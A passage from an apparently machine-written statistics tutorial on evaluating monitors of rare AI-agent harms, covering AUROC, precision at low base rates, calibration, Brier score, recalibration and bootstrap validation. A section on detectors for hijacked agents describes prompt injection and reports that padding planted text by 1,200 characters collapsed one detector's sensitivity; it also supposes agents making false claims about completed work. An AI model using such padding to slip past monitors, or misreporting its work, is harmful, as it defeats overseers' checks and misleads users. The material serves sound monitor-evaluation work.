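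A traditional rule requires at least 10 harmful cases per predictor, and some statisticians recommend 20. Twenty harmful turns would therefore support one or two predictors. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* points out that the rule applies to every candidate predictor the developer considered, so someone who tries 30 and keeps the best two must count all 30.

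With too few events, the weights tend to be too extreme. In one set of simulations in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016), the model exaggerated a weight by 8.4% on average with 6 to 10 events per predictor, and by 2.9% with 20 to 30. A more drastic failure is separation, when the predictors divide the observed outcomes perfectly. If all 20 harmful turns involved tools, for example, the best-fitting weight for tool use would be infinite. Firth's correction, a penalty on extreme weights, keeps the weight finite. It also removed nearly all of the bias in the simulations above. In a model with no predictors, it gives the same estimate as Jeffreys smoothing.

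Van Smeden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the ten-event rule is weak, partly because total sample size also matters. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes replacements that account for how common the event is and how well the predictors work. The paper's own method simulates many datasets to find the sample size at which, for example, 80% of the resulting models would perform well enough. The ten-event rule is still a useful warning that 20 harmful turns are too few for a model with dozens of predictors.

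### Calculating AUROC by hand

Suppose a model scores eight turns. The three harmful ones receive 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, and the five harmless ones receive 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. There are 15 ways to pair a harmful turn with a harmless one.

- The harmful turn at 0.80 beats all five harmless turns, for 5 points.
- The one at 0.40 beats three and ties with one, for 3.5 points.
- The one at 0.10 beats two, for 2 points.

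The AUROC is 10.5/15, or 0.70. Random scores would average 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1.

To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. The false-alarm rate is another name for the false-positive rate.

| Flag turns scoring at least | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 60% | 40% |
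| 0.10 | 100% | 60% | 50% |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate is one point on that curve. An operator who accepts false alarms on 20% of harmless turns can catch a third of the harmful ones with this model.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The area under it is usually estimated by average precision. This is the mean of the precisions at the thresholds where the model first flags each harmful turn, which here is (100% + 50% + 50%)/3, or 0.67. A random ranking of these eight turns would score about 0.53 on average. In a large test set, the average score for a random ranking is close to the share of harmful turns.

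If the test set contained 100 copies of each harmless turn, the AUROC would still be 0.70, but average precision would fall to 0.34. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example that starts with 100 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones. When the harmless cases were repeated until harm made up 1% of the set, the ROC curve did not change, but the average precision expected from random scores fell from 0.512 to 0.011. Average precisions from two test sets are therefore comparable only if harm is equally common in both.

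### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the share of cases that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 - π)f).

Suppose 20 turns per 100,000 are harmful, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. In 200,000 turns, it catches 36 of the 40 harmful ones and flags about 2,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 36/2,036, or about 1.8%.

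| Share of cases that are harmful | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 8% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 64.7% |
| 0.02% (20 per 100,000) | 1.8% |

The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.018%, slightly below the rate of harm, for half of its flags to be correct.

Whether a precision of 1.8% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. Reviewers who read the 2,036 flagged turns would find 36 harmful ones, whereas the same number of random turns would probably contain none. But if each flag stopped the agent, users would face about 56 needless interruptions for every justified one.

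*PreAct-Bench* also reports precision for a population in which 8% of records are unethical. This approximates the share of malicious requests in real user queries, which the benchmark's developers acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical records and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the monitors they list met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical records, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%.

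A rate of 8% is more realistic than 50%, but it is still 400 times the rate in the invented example. Gemma's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 14%, which would reduce its precision to about 0.1% at 20 harmful cases per 100,000. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision, but even if it had raised no false alarms on 500 harmless records, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. Its precision at 20 harmful cases per 100,000 could then be as low as 2%.

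### Detectors for hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at 11 evaluations of systems for detecting hijacked or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

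They then tested several detectors on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions from AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent sessions. The table gives the precision each detector would have if 2% of sessions were attacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools used and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.076 |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.238 |
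| AlignmentCheck, a prompt for a language model, run on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.073 |

The logistic model caught 77% of the attacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. The logistic model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The reported 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, so an operator with a different mix should expect a different precision.

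Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision at 2% by reweighting, which means measuring s and f on the full test set and setting π to 2% in the formula above. In an earlier version of the study, they instead discarded attacked sessions until those left made up 2% of the total. This left about 17 attacked sessions alongside the 825 harmless ones, and the logistic model's interval was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting. Reweighting is clearly better here because it uses all 831 attacked sessions, but it assumes that attacked and harmless sessions in real use would score like those in the test.

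### Why an AUROC may not carry over to real use

Removing harmless cases at random to balance a test set doesn't change the expected AUROC, but changing which kinds of case are in the set can. Suppose 10% of an assistant's turns use tools, and every false claim about completed work occurs in one of those turns. A model that only checks whether a turn used tools would have an AUROC of about 0.95 on all traffic, because each harmful turn scores higher than the roughly 90% of harmless turns without tools and ties with the rest. Among turns that use tools, its AUROC would be 0.5, so it wouldn't help a reviewer who already knows to look at those turns.

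Artificial test sets can also contain accidental clues, which are a form of leakage in the broader sense. A simple word-counting detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues found that the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, one of many traces left by the language model that generated the data. The word-counting detector scored only 0.520 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of other agents. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 there, no better than chance.

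AlignmentCheck, which checks whether each action serves the user's request, needed no training on either benchmark and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But its precision there would be only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. It may also have had an advantage on AgentDojo, because Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark.

Attackers can also control some of the clues. The logistic model relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the model's sensitivity from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still work.

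### Choosing a measure

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the common criticism that AUROC is misleading when events are rare and should be replaced by the area under the precision-recall curve. They argue that AUROC has a clear meaning and measures only discrimination, whereas the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation and mixes discrimination with how common the event is. They still consider AUROC insufficient by itself, because no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

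McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that correcting a misranked pair of neighbouring cases raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is ranked, but raises the precision-recall area more when the pair is near the top. Precision-recall area therefore suits a team that can review only the highest scores, but selecting models by it can favour groups in which harm is more common. In simulations with event rates of 5% in one group and 1% in another, this method mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. A developer who selects models this way could neglect languages in which harm is rarer.

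AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss unsafe cases at the threshold chosen for use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out planted instructions. It had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one of ten attempts was unsafe. In another test, training a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This test was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced sensitivity.

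The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task when the checks are independent. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Keeping them to the 0.018% in the earlier calculation would take about 16,600 cases.

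| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Compare scoring methods before their use is known | AUROC |
| Choose 500 turns a week for people to read | Precision among the 500 highest scores |
| Stop an agent automatically | Sensitivity at a tolerable false-alarm rate per task, and precision at the real rate of harm |
| Decide whether a monitor is worth running | Benefit of the harm it catches, minus the cost of false alarms |

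A difference in AUROC has no fixed value in money or harm prevented. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, recommends applying the actual decision rule to held-out data and evaluating the outcomes using the user's own event rate and costs. In the earlier example, the detector raises about 56 false alarms for each harmful turn it catches. Running costs aside, it is worth using only if the benefit of catching one harmful turn outweighs the burden of those false alarms.

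The same trade-off can set the threshold for acting on a single case. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting at a predicted risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. The riskiest turns in the logistic example have a predicted risk of 0.15%, so acting on them makes sense only if it is acceptable to have about 665 false alarms for each harmful turn caught. That calculation is valid only if the 0.15% is accurate, which a good AUROC doesn't guarantee.

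## Checking that stated probabilities match observed frequencies

A risk model can rank cases well and still give probabilities that lead to bad decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data from 2 million British patients, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, whereas the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110. A monitor that overestimated risk in the same way would stop far too many agent tasks.

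### From the average risk to single cases

The weakest test of calibration compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate. Suppose a model's predicted risks for 200,000 new turns add up to 30, and people find 20 harmful turns. The ratio of observed to expected events is 0.67, so the model seems to overestimate risk. A 95% interval for a count of 20 runs from about 12 to 31, which gives a ratio of 0.41 to 1.03. Because that range includes 1, the difference could still be due to chance.

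The calibration intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 - p). It is the value of a that best fits

ln(actual odds) = a + ln(predicted odds).

The target for a is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. For rare harms, a is close to the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio, which is -0.41 here.

A model can get the average right while its risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration slope, b, detects this:

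ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds).

The slope b should be 1, and a value below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme. In the earlier logistic example, the predicted odds of harm are about 33 times as high for turns with both warning signs as for turns with neither. If the slope were 0.5, the actual ratio would be √33, or about 6. A slope below 1 usually occurs because the model has too many predictors for the number of events.

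A calibration curve checks calibration across the whole range of predictions. It plots the observed rate against the predicted risk, smoothed by averaging over cases with similar predictions. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve can leave the diagonal even when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, for example if the predicted risks are too low at both ends and too high in the middle. A commonly suggested minimum for drawing a curve is 200 events and 200 non-events. At a rate of 20 events per 100,000 turns, getting 200 events would take about a million reliably labeled turns.

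A significance test is a poor substitute for the calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the test often gives a non-significant result in small samples, which people then take as proof of good calibration. In very large samples, even trivial errors are statistically significant.

The strictest standard of calibration requires a model to predict the right risk for every combination of predictors, which no real model does. A practical alternative is to check calibration within groups of similar cases. Suppose again that 10% of turns use tools and that all the false claims occur in those turns. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 for every turn would match the overall rate, but the real rate would be 200 per 100,000 in turns with tools and zero in the rest. Checking each language separately could reveal the same kind of error if each language had enough events.

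All these tests also depend on the labels being correct. In the invented example, a model calibrated to the judge's flags would predict an average of 20 per 100,000, although the corrected rate is about 11. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar effect in a customer-service benchmark where 24 of 50 tasks contained errors. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers used only the other 26 tasks, the agents' confidence generally matched their success rates much better.

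### Expected calibration error

Many AI papers summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in bin b - average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. The usual choice is ten bins of equal width, so the lowest one covers predictions from 0 to 10%.

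For rare harms, every prediction may fall in that lowest bin. The ECE then measures only the error in the average prediction, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of all turns have a true risk of 35 per 100,000 and the other half a risk of 5 per 100,000, but a model swaps the two. The average prediction and the true rate are both 20 per 100,000, so the ECE is zero apart from sampling error. If the average prediction were ten times too high, at 200 per 100,000, the ECE would still be only 0.0018, which would look excellent next to the values of 0.05 or more that are common in tests of language models.

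Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but add noise. ECE uses the absolute value of the difference in each bin, so chance differences in either direction count as error, and even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE (*V-ECE*, 2026). Suppose a model correctly gives each of 200,000 turns a risk very close to 20 per 100,000, and the evaluator sorts the turns into bins of equal size.

| Bins | Expected events per bin | Average ECE of this perfect model, per 100,000 |
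|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 38 |

With 100 bins, the apparent error is larger than the rate of harm. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) treats the number of bins as a statistical choice, because wide bins hide errors and narrow ones make real errors harder to detect. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width, but equal-count bins do not fix a shortage of harmful events. An evaluator can at least simulate outcomes from the model's predicted risks, calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) of each simulated dataset, and check whether the real ECE is larger than the simulated values.

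### The Brier score and log loss

Two other measures score each prediction against its outcome without using bins. Let p be the predicted probability, and let y be 1 if the case was harmful and 0 if it was not. The Brier score is the average of

(p - y)²,

and log loss is the average of

-[y ln p + (1 - y) ln(1 - p)].

Lower is better for both. In expectation, no forecast beats the true probability. If the true probability of harm is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

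q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = q(1 - q) + (p - q)².

The forecaster controls only (p - q)², which is smallest when p equals q. For log loss, the slope of the expected score with respect to p is -q/p + (1 - q)/(1 - p), which is zero only when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes either score worse on average.

At low rates, however, good and very bad forecasts get nearly the same Brier score. The table gives expected scores, multiplied by 100,000, for a forecaster who assigns every turn the same probability when the true rate is 20 per 100,000.

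| Forecast per 100,000 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.000 | Infinite |
| 2 | 19.999 | 218 |
| 20 (correct) | 19.996 | 190 |
| 50 | 20.005 | 202 |
| 200 | 20.32 | 324 |

A forecast that harm never happens has a Brier score only 0.02% worse than the correct forecast, and better than a forecast of 50. In general, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast of more than twice the true rate. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) shows that for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson concludes that forecasters should replace the Brier score with measures based on likelihood, such as log loss.

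That conclusion holds for rare harms but is too strong for common events. The infinite penalty for a forecast of zero is one reason Williams and colleagues smooth their forecasts. But log loss also favours low forecasts somewhat. In the table, a forecast ten times too high has a loss 134 higher than the correct one, while a forecast ten times too low has a loss only 28 higher. A developer who fears underestimates most would want the larger penalty on the low forecast.

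### What a good score consists of

The Brier score can be split into three parts that show why a forecast scored well. If the evaluator groups cases that received the same prediction, the score equals

Σ (n_k / n)(p_k - y_k)² - Σ (n_k / n)(y_k - ȳ)² + ȳ(1 - ȳ),

where p_k is the prediction for group k, y_k is the group's observed rate and ȳ is the overall rate. The first sum is the calibration error. The sum after it is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' observed rates differ from the overall rate. The last term depends only on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event.

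Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent tasks go wrong. A model gives 200 of the tasks a 50% risk, and 60 of those go wrong. It gives the other 800 a 5% risk, and 40 of those go wrong.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| The model, with 50% changed to 30% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 10% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

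A forecast of 10% for every task is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which tasks to check. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* about weather forecasters who always give the long-run average. The 10% forecast has an ECE of zero and the model has an ECE of 0.04, so a developer who looked only at ECE would choose the 10% forecast.

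Brier scores from different datasets are also hard to compare because they depend partly on the base rate. A forecaster who knew the true risk of every case would score 0.25 if each risk were 50%, but 0.09 if each were 10%. A common remedy is the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score for always predicting the base rate. It is 0 for a model that does only as well as predicting the base rate and 1 for a model that predicts every outcome perfectly.

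For rare events, even an excellent model has a scaled Brier score close to 0. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of a dementia risk score, reports a Brier score of 0.010 for an outcome with an average predicted risk of about 1%. Always predicting the observed rate also scored 0.010. The model may still have been informative, because even the true probabilities can score close to the base-rate forecast, as Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. In the example where only turns with tools are harmful, a model that gave those turns the correct risk of 200 per 100,000 and all others zero would have an AUROC of about 0.95 but a scaled Brier score of only 0.002. Its log loss would be 24% lower than the base-rate forecast's, so log loss shows the improvement much more clearly.

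### Agents that predict their own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how easily a model can improve its calibration by learning the base rate. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks. It rewarded the agent for succeeding and, at each step, for stating a confidence close to the final outcome, as measured by the Brier score. The reward also included a term to keep the agent from always stating extreme or identical confidence, and Hathidara tested four versions of it. A control agent was rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, not for its accuracy.

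On 128 new tasks, the results looked impressive.

| All steps | Untrained | Control | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Average confidence | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8.2% to 16.3% |

About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate, which ranged from 4.6% to 5.7% across the agents. Forecasting each agent's base rate at every step would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores, and an ECE near zero. Over all steps, these two measures therefore provide no evidence that the agents learned anything beyond the base rate.

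Other results show some learning. In the first three steps, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.15 to 0.16 a constant forecast would get. Their AUROC for those steps was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.69 before training and 0.71 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents mostly got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but did not measurably improve at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Each version had only one training run, and the study measured failure at simple tasks, not harmful behaviour.

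Pooling all the steps of a task can also hide calibration errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested agents built on four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooled results hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

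Recalibration changes a model's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest kind corrects for a change in the base rate, which matters because developers often test on sets where harm is far more common than in real use. The correction multiplies every predicted odds by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use) / (odds of harm in the test set).

Suppose a model gives calibrated risks on a test set where 50% of cases are harmful, and the developer wants to use it on traffic where 20 turns per 100,000 are harmful. The odds of harm are 1 in the test set and about 0.0002 in the traffic, so the correction multiplies the model's odds by 0.0002. A turn with a score of 90% has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, which become 0.0018 after the correction, a risk of 0.18%. On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts 8.5 from the intercept.

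| Score on the balanced test set | Risk in use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.18% |
| 99% | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 17% |
| 99.98% | 50% |

A turn needs a score of 99.98% before it is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If scores that high are calibrated on the test set, about 5,000 of the cases that get them are harmful for every one that is harmless, so a test set of 1,000 cases is too small to show whether they are right. Errors in the new base rate also affect the risks in the table. If the true rate were 11 per 100,000 instead of 20, most of those risks would be almost twice as high as they should be.

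Like the reweighting of precision for hijacked agents, this correction assumes that harmful and harmless cases in real use resemble those in the test set. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from one hospital with a random sample of the population, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A test set that combines attacks written by professional testers with harmless turns from ordinary users has the same flaw, because the model may learn to recognise the testers' style.

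A change in the base rate may not show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on data in which 31% of patients had the disease. In a later test in Innsbruck, 44% had it, so correcting for the base rate would have raised every predicted risk. But the risks were already too high (calibration intercept -1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63).

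### Recalibrating with new labels

It is safer to label cases from actual use and estimate the correction from them. Shifting the intercept requires the fewest harmful cases. When harms are rare, the standard error of the intercept is about 1/√(number of harmful cases). The 95% interval for the correction therefore extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction with 20 harmful cases, and about 1.2 with 100.

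Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, estimates both an intercept and a slope. If the log-odds scores of the harmful cases have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±0.44 with 20 harmful cases and ±0.20 with 100. With 20 harmful cases, a measured slope of 0.7 could easily arise by chance when the true slope is 1, and correcting for it could make the estimated risks less accurate.

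Platt scaling assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale can correct the errors in a model's probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that this assumption often fails for models trained after discarding most of the harmless cases. They suggest that Platt scaling may be appropriate for such a model if it would also have worked for the same kind of model trained on all the data.

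Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected risk never falls as the score rises, without fitting a straight line. It sorts cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. If four equal groups have observed rates of 1%, 3%, 2% and 8%, the middle two become one group at 2.5%. This can correct a curve of almost any rising shape, but it also fits chance variation. If the lowest-scoring cases include no harm, it gives them a risk of exactly zero, and a single later harmful case with a score that low would make the log loss infinite.

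*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared these methods on five public datasets. In the most unbalanced one, 34 of 2,417 cases were positive. Discarding negative cases until the training data were balanced raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, but the comparison model also used balanced data, so the test could not separate the effect of the training set's size from the effect of the changed base rate. Liu also trained models on data with artificial positive cases, made by blending real ones. The base-rate formula could not correct those models' probabilities, because blending changes what positive cases look like. Platt scaling reduced their average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. The evidence for isotonic regression with 34 positive cases is weak, since a model that always predicted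 the base rate would also have an ECE near zero.

The table gives rough minimums. The figure for isotonic regression is based on the assumption that isotonic regression needs at least as many events as a calibration curve, because both estimate the whole curve.

| Correction | Harmful cases needed | Turns to label at 20 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 20 for a rough correction, 100 for a fairly precise one | 100,000 to 500,000 |
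| Intercept and slope | 100 | 500,000 |
| Isotonic regression | 200 or more | 1 million or more |

Sampling high-scoring turns more heavily, and weighting them to account for this, reduces the number of turns that need labels. With 20 confirmed harmful turns, the developer in the invented example can roughly correct the intercept but should probably not adjust the slope.

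## Bootstrap validation of a risk model

A risk model nearly always scores better on the data used to build it than on new cases from the same source. This difference is called the model's optimism. It arises because fitting adjusts the weights to best suit those particular cases, including any chance patterns in them. If most of the 20 confirmed harmful turns in the invented example happened to fall on a Tuesday, a model with weekday as a predictor would assign Tuesdays a higher risk. That would raise its AUROC on these turns but lower it on next month's.

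Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, measured optimism directly by dividing large medical datasets into small ones. They built 150 models to predict emergency caesarean delivery, each from about 25 caesareans and 100 other births. The average AUROC was 0.741 on the births used to build each model and 0.681 on the births in the other small datasets. A developer with only one small dataset has no new cases to test the model on and has to estimate the optimism from that dataset.

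### Harrell's correction

The statistician Frank Harrell and colleagues described the usual method in 1996. It uses random resamples of the original dataset to imitate going from one dataset to the wider population. Each resample stands in for the developer's dataset, and the original dataset stands in for the population.

1. Build the model on the full dataset and calculate its AUROC there, which is the apparent AUROC.
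2. Draw a resample of the same size from the dataset, with replacement. If turns come from shared conversations, draw whole conversations.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on the resample.
4. Calculate the new model's AUROC on the resample and on the original dataset, and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times. The average difference is the estimated optimism.
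6. Subtract the estimated optimism from the apparent AUROC.

Suppose the developer has the 20 harmful turns and a random sample of 2,000 harmless ones. The developer tries ten predictors, keeps the most useful and gets an apparent AUROC of 0.85. The table shows four of the 500 bootstrap resamples.

| Resample | AUROC on the resample | AUROC on the original data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
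| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | -0.01 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 500 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

The corrected AUROC is 0.85 - 0.06, or 0.79. The developer still uses the original model, since the other 500 serve only to estimate how much to subtract.

The correction can change which model seems best. In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021) predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack for 2,188 patients from the GUSTO-I trial. Going from 8 to 17 predictors raised the apparent AUROC from 0.819 to 0.832, but the corrected AUROC rose only from 0.810 to 0.811.

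### What to repeat in every resample

Any choice that the developer made by looking at the data can add optimism, so step 3 has to include all of them:

- the choice of predictors, starting from every candidate the developer tried;
- tuning, such as setting the strength of a penalty on large weights;
- the threshold for flagging a turn, when the aim is to correct sensitivity or precision;
- any judge prompt that the developer adjusted on the same turns.

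Leaving one model-building step out of the bootstrap can remove almost the whole correction for optimism. Suppose the developer tests 30 independent predictors unrelated to harm and keeps the one with the best AUROC. With 20 harmful turns and 2,000 harmless ones, that predictor would have an apparent AUROC of about 0.65 by chance, although its true AUROC is 0.5. If the developer only refits its weight in each resample, the estimated optimism will be close to zero, because changing a single weight doesn't change the ranking unless the sign flips. Repeating the search through all 30 predictors in each resample would bring the corrected AUROC down to about 0.54.

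Adjusting the judge prompt is probably the hardest step to repeat. People usually rewrite the prompt by hand after reading the judge's mistakes, which is impractical to do 500 times. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, accept that some steps are hard to automate and need a compromise. The simplest compromise here is to adjust the prompt on one set of turns and use different turns to build and validate the risk model.

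### Correcting the calibration slope

The same steps work for the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* that a logistic regression without a penalty always has a slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it, even if the model is wrong. This apparent slope is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

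Suppose the 500 resampled models have an average slope of 0.80 on the original data. The optimism is 1 - 0.80, or 0.20, so the corrected slope is 0.80. The developer can then multiply every weight by 0.80 and re-estimate the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matches the observed rate. In the earlier logistic example, the weight for a failed tool call would fall from 2.5 to 2.0, so a failed call would multiply the odds of harm by about 7 instead of 12. With few events, the 0.80 is a rough estimate. Riley and Collins cite evidence that methods for shrinking weights are least stable in small datasets, where they are most needed.

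### The .632 variants, cross-validation and held-out data

Harrell's correction can subtract too little because the resample and the original data overlap. The chance that a resample of n draws misses a particular case is (1 - 1/n)^n, or about 36.8%, so a resample contains about 63.2% of the original cases on average. The AUROC on the original data is therefore computed partly on cases used to fit the model.

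The .632 method uses the cases that each resample missed. If A is the apparent AUROC and U is the average AUROC on the missed cases, the estimate is

0.368 × A + 0.632 × U.

This can still be too high when a model has fitted its own data very closely, because A is then far too high. The .632+ method gives U more weight in that situation. It measures overfitting as R = (A - U)/(A - 0.5), where 0.5 is the AUROC of a useless model, and replaces the weight of 0.632 with

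w = 0.632/(1 - 0.368R).

If U is 0.74 in the invented example, the .632 estimate is 0.78. R is 0.31, so w is 0.71 and the .632+ estimate is 0.77, compared with 0.79 from Harrell's method.

Cross-validation avoids the overlap altogether. In the ten-fold version, the developer divides the data into ten groups, builds a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. The result depends heavily on the random division. When Smith and colleagues analysed one caesarean dataset 50 times, estimates from a single round of ten-fold cross-validation ranged from 0.594 to 0.773. Averaging 20 rounds narrowed the range to 0.669–0.707, compared with 0.686–0.700 for the bootstrap. Harrell (2017) says in *Split-Sample Model Validation* that matching the bootstrap takes about 100 rounds.

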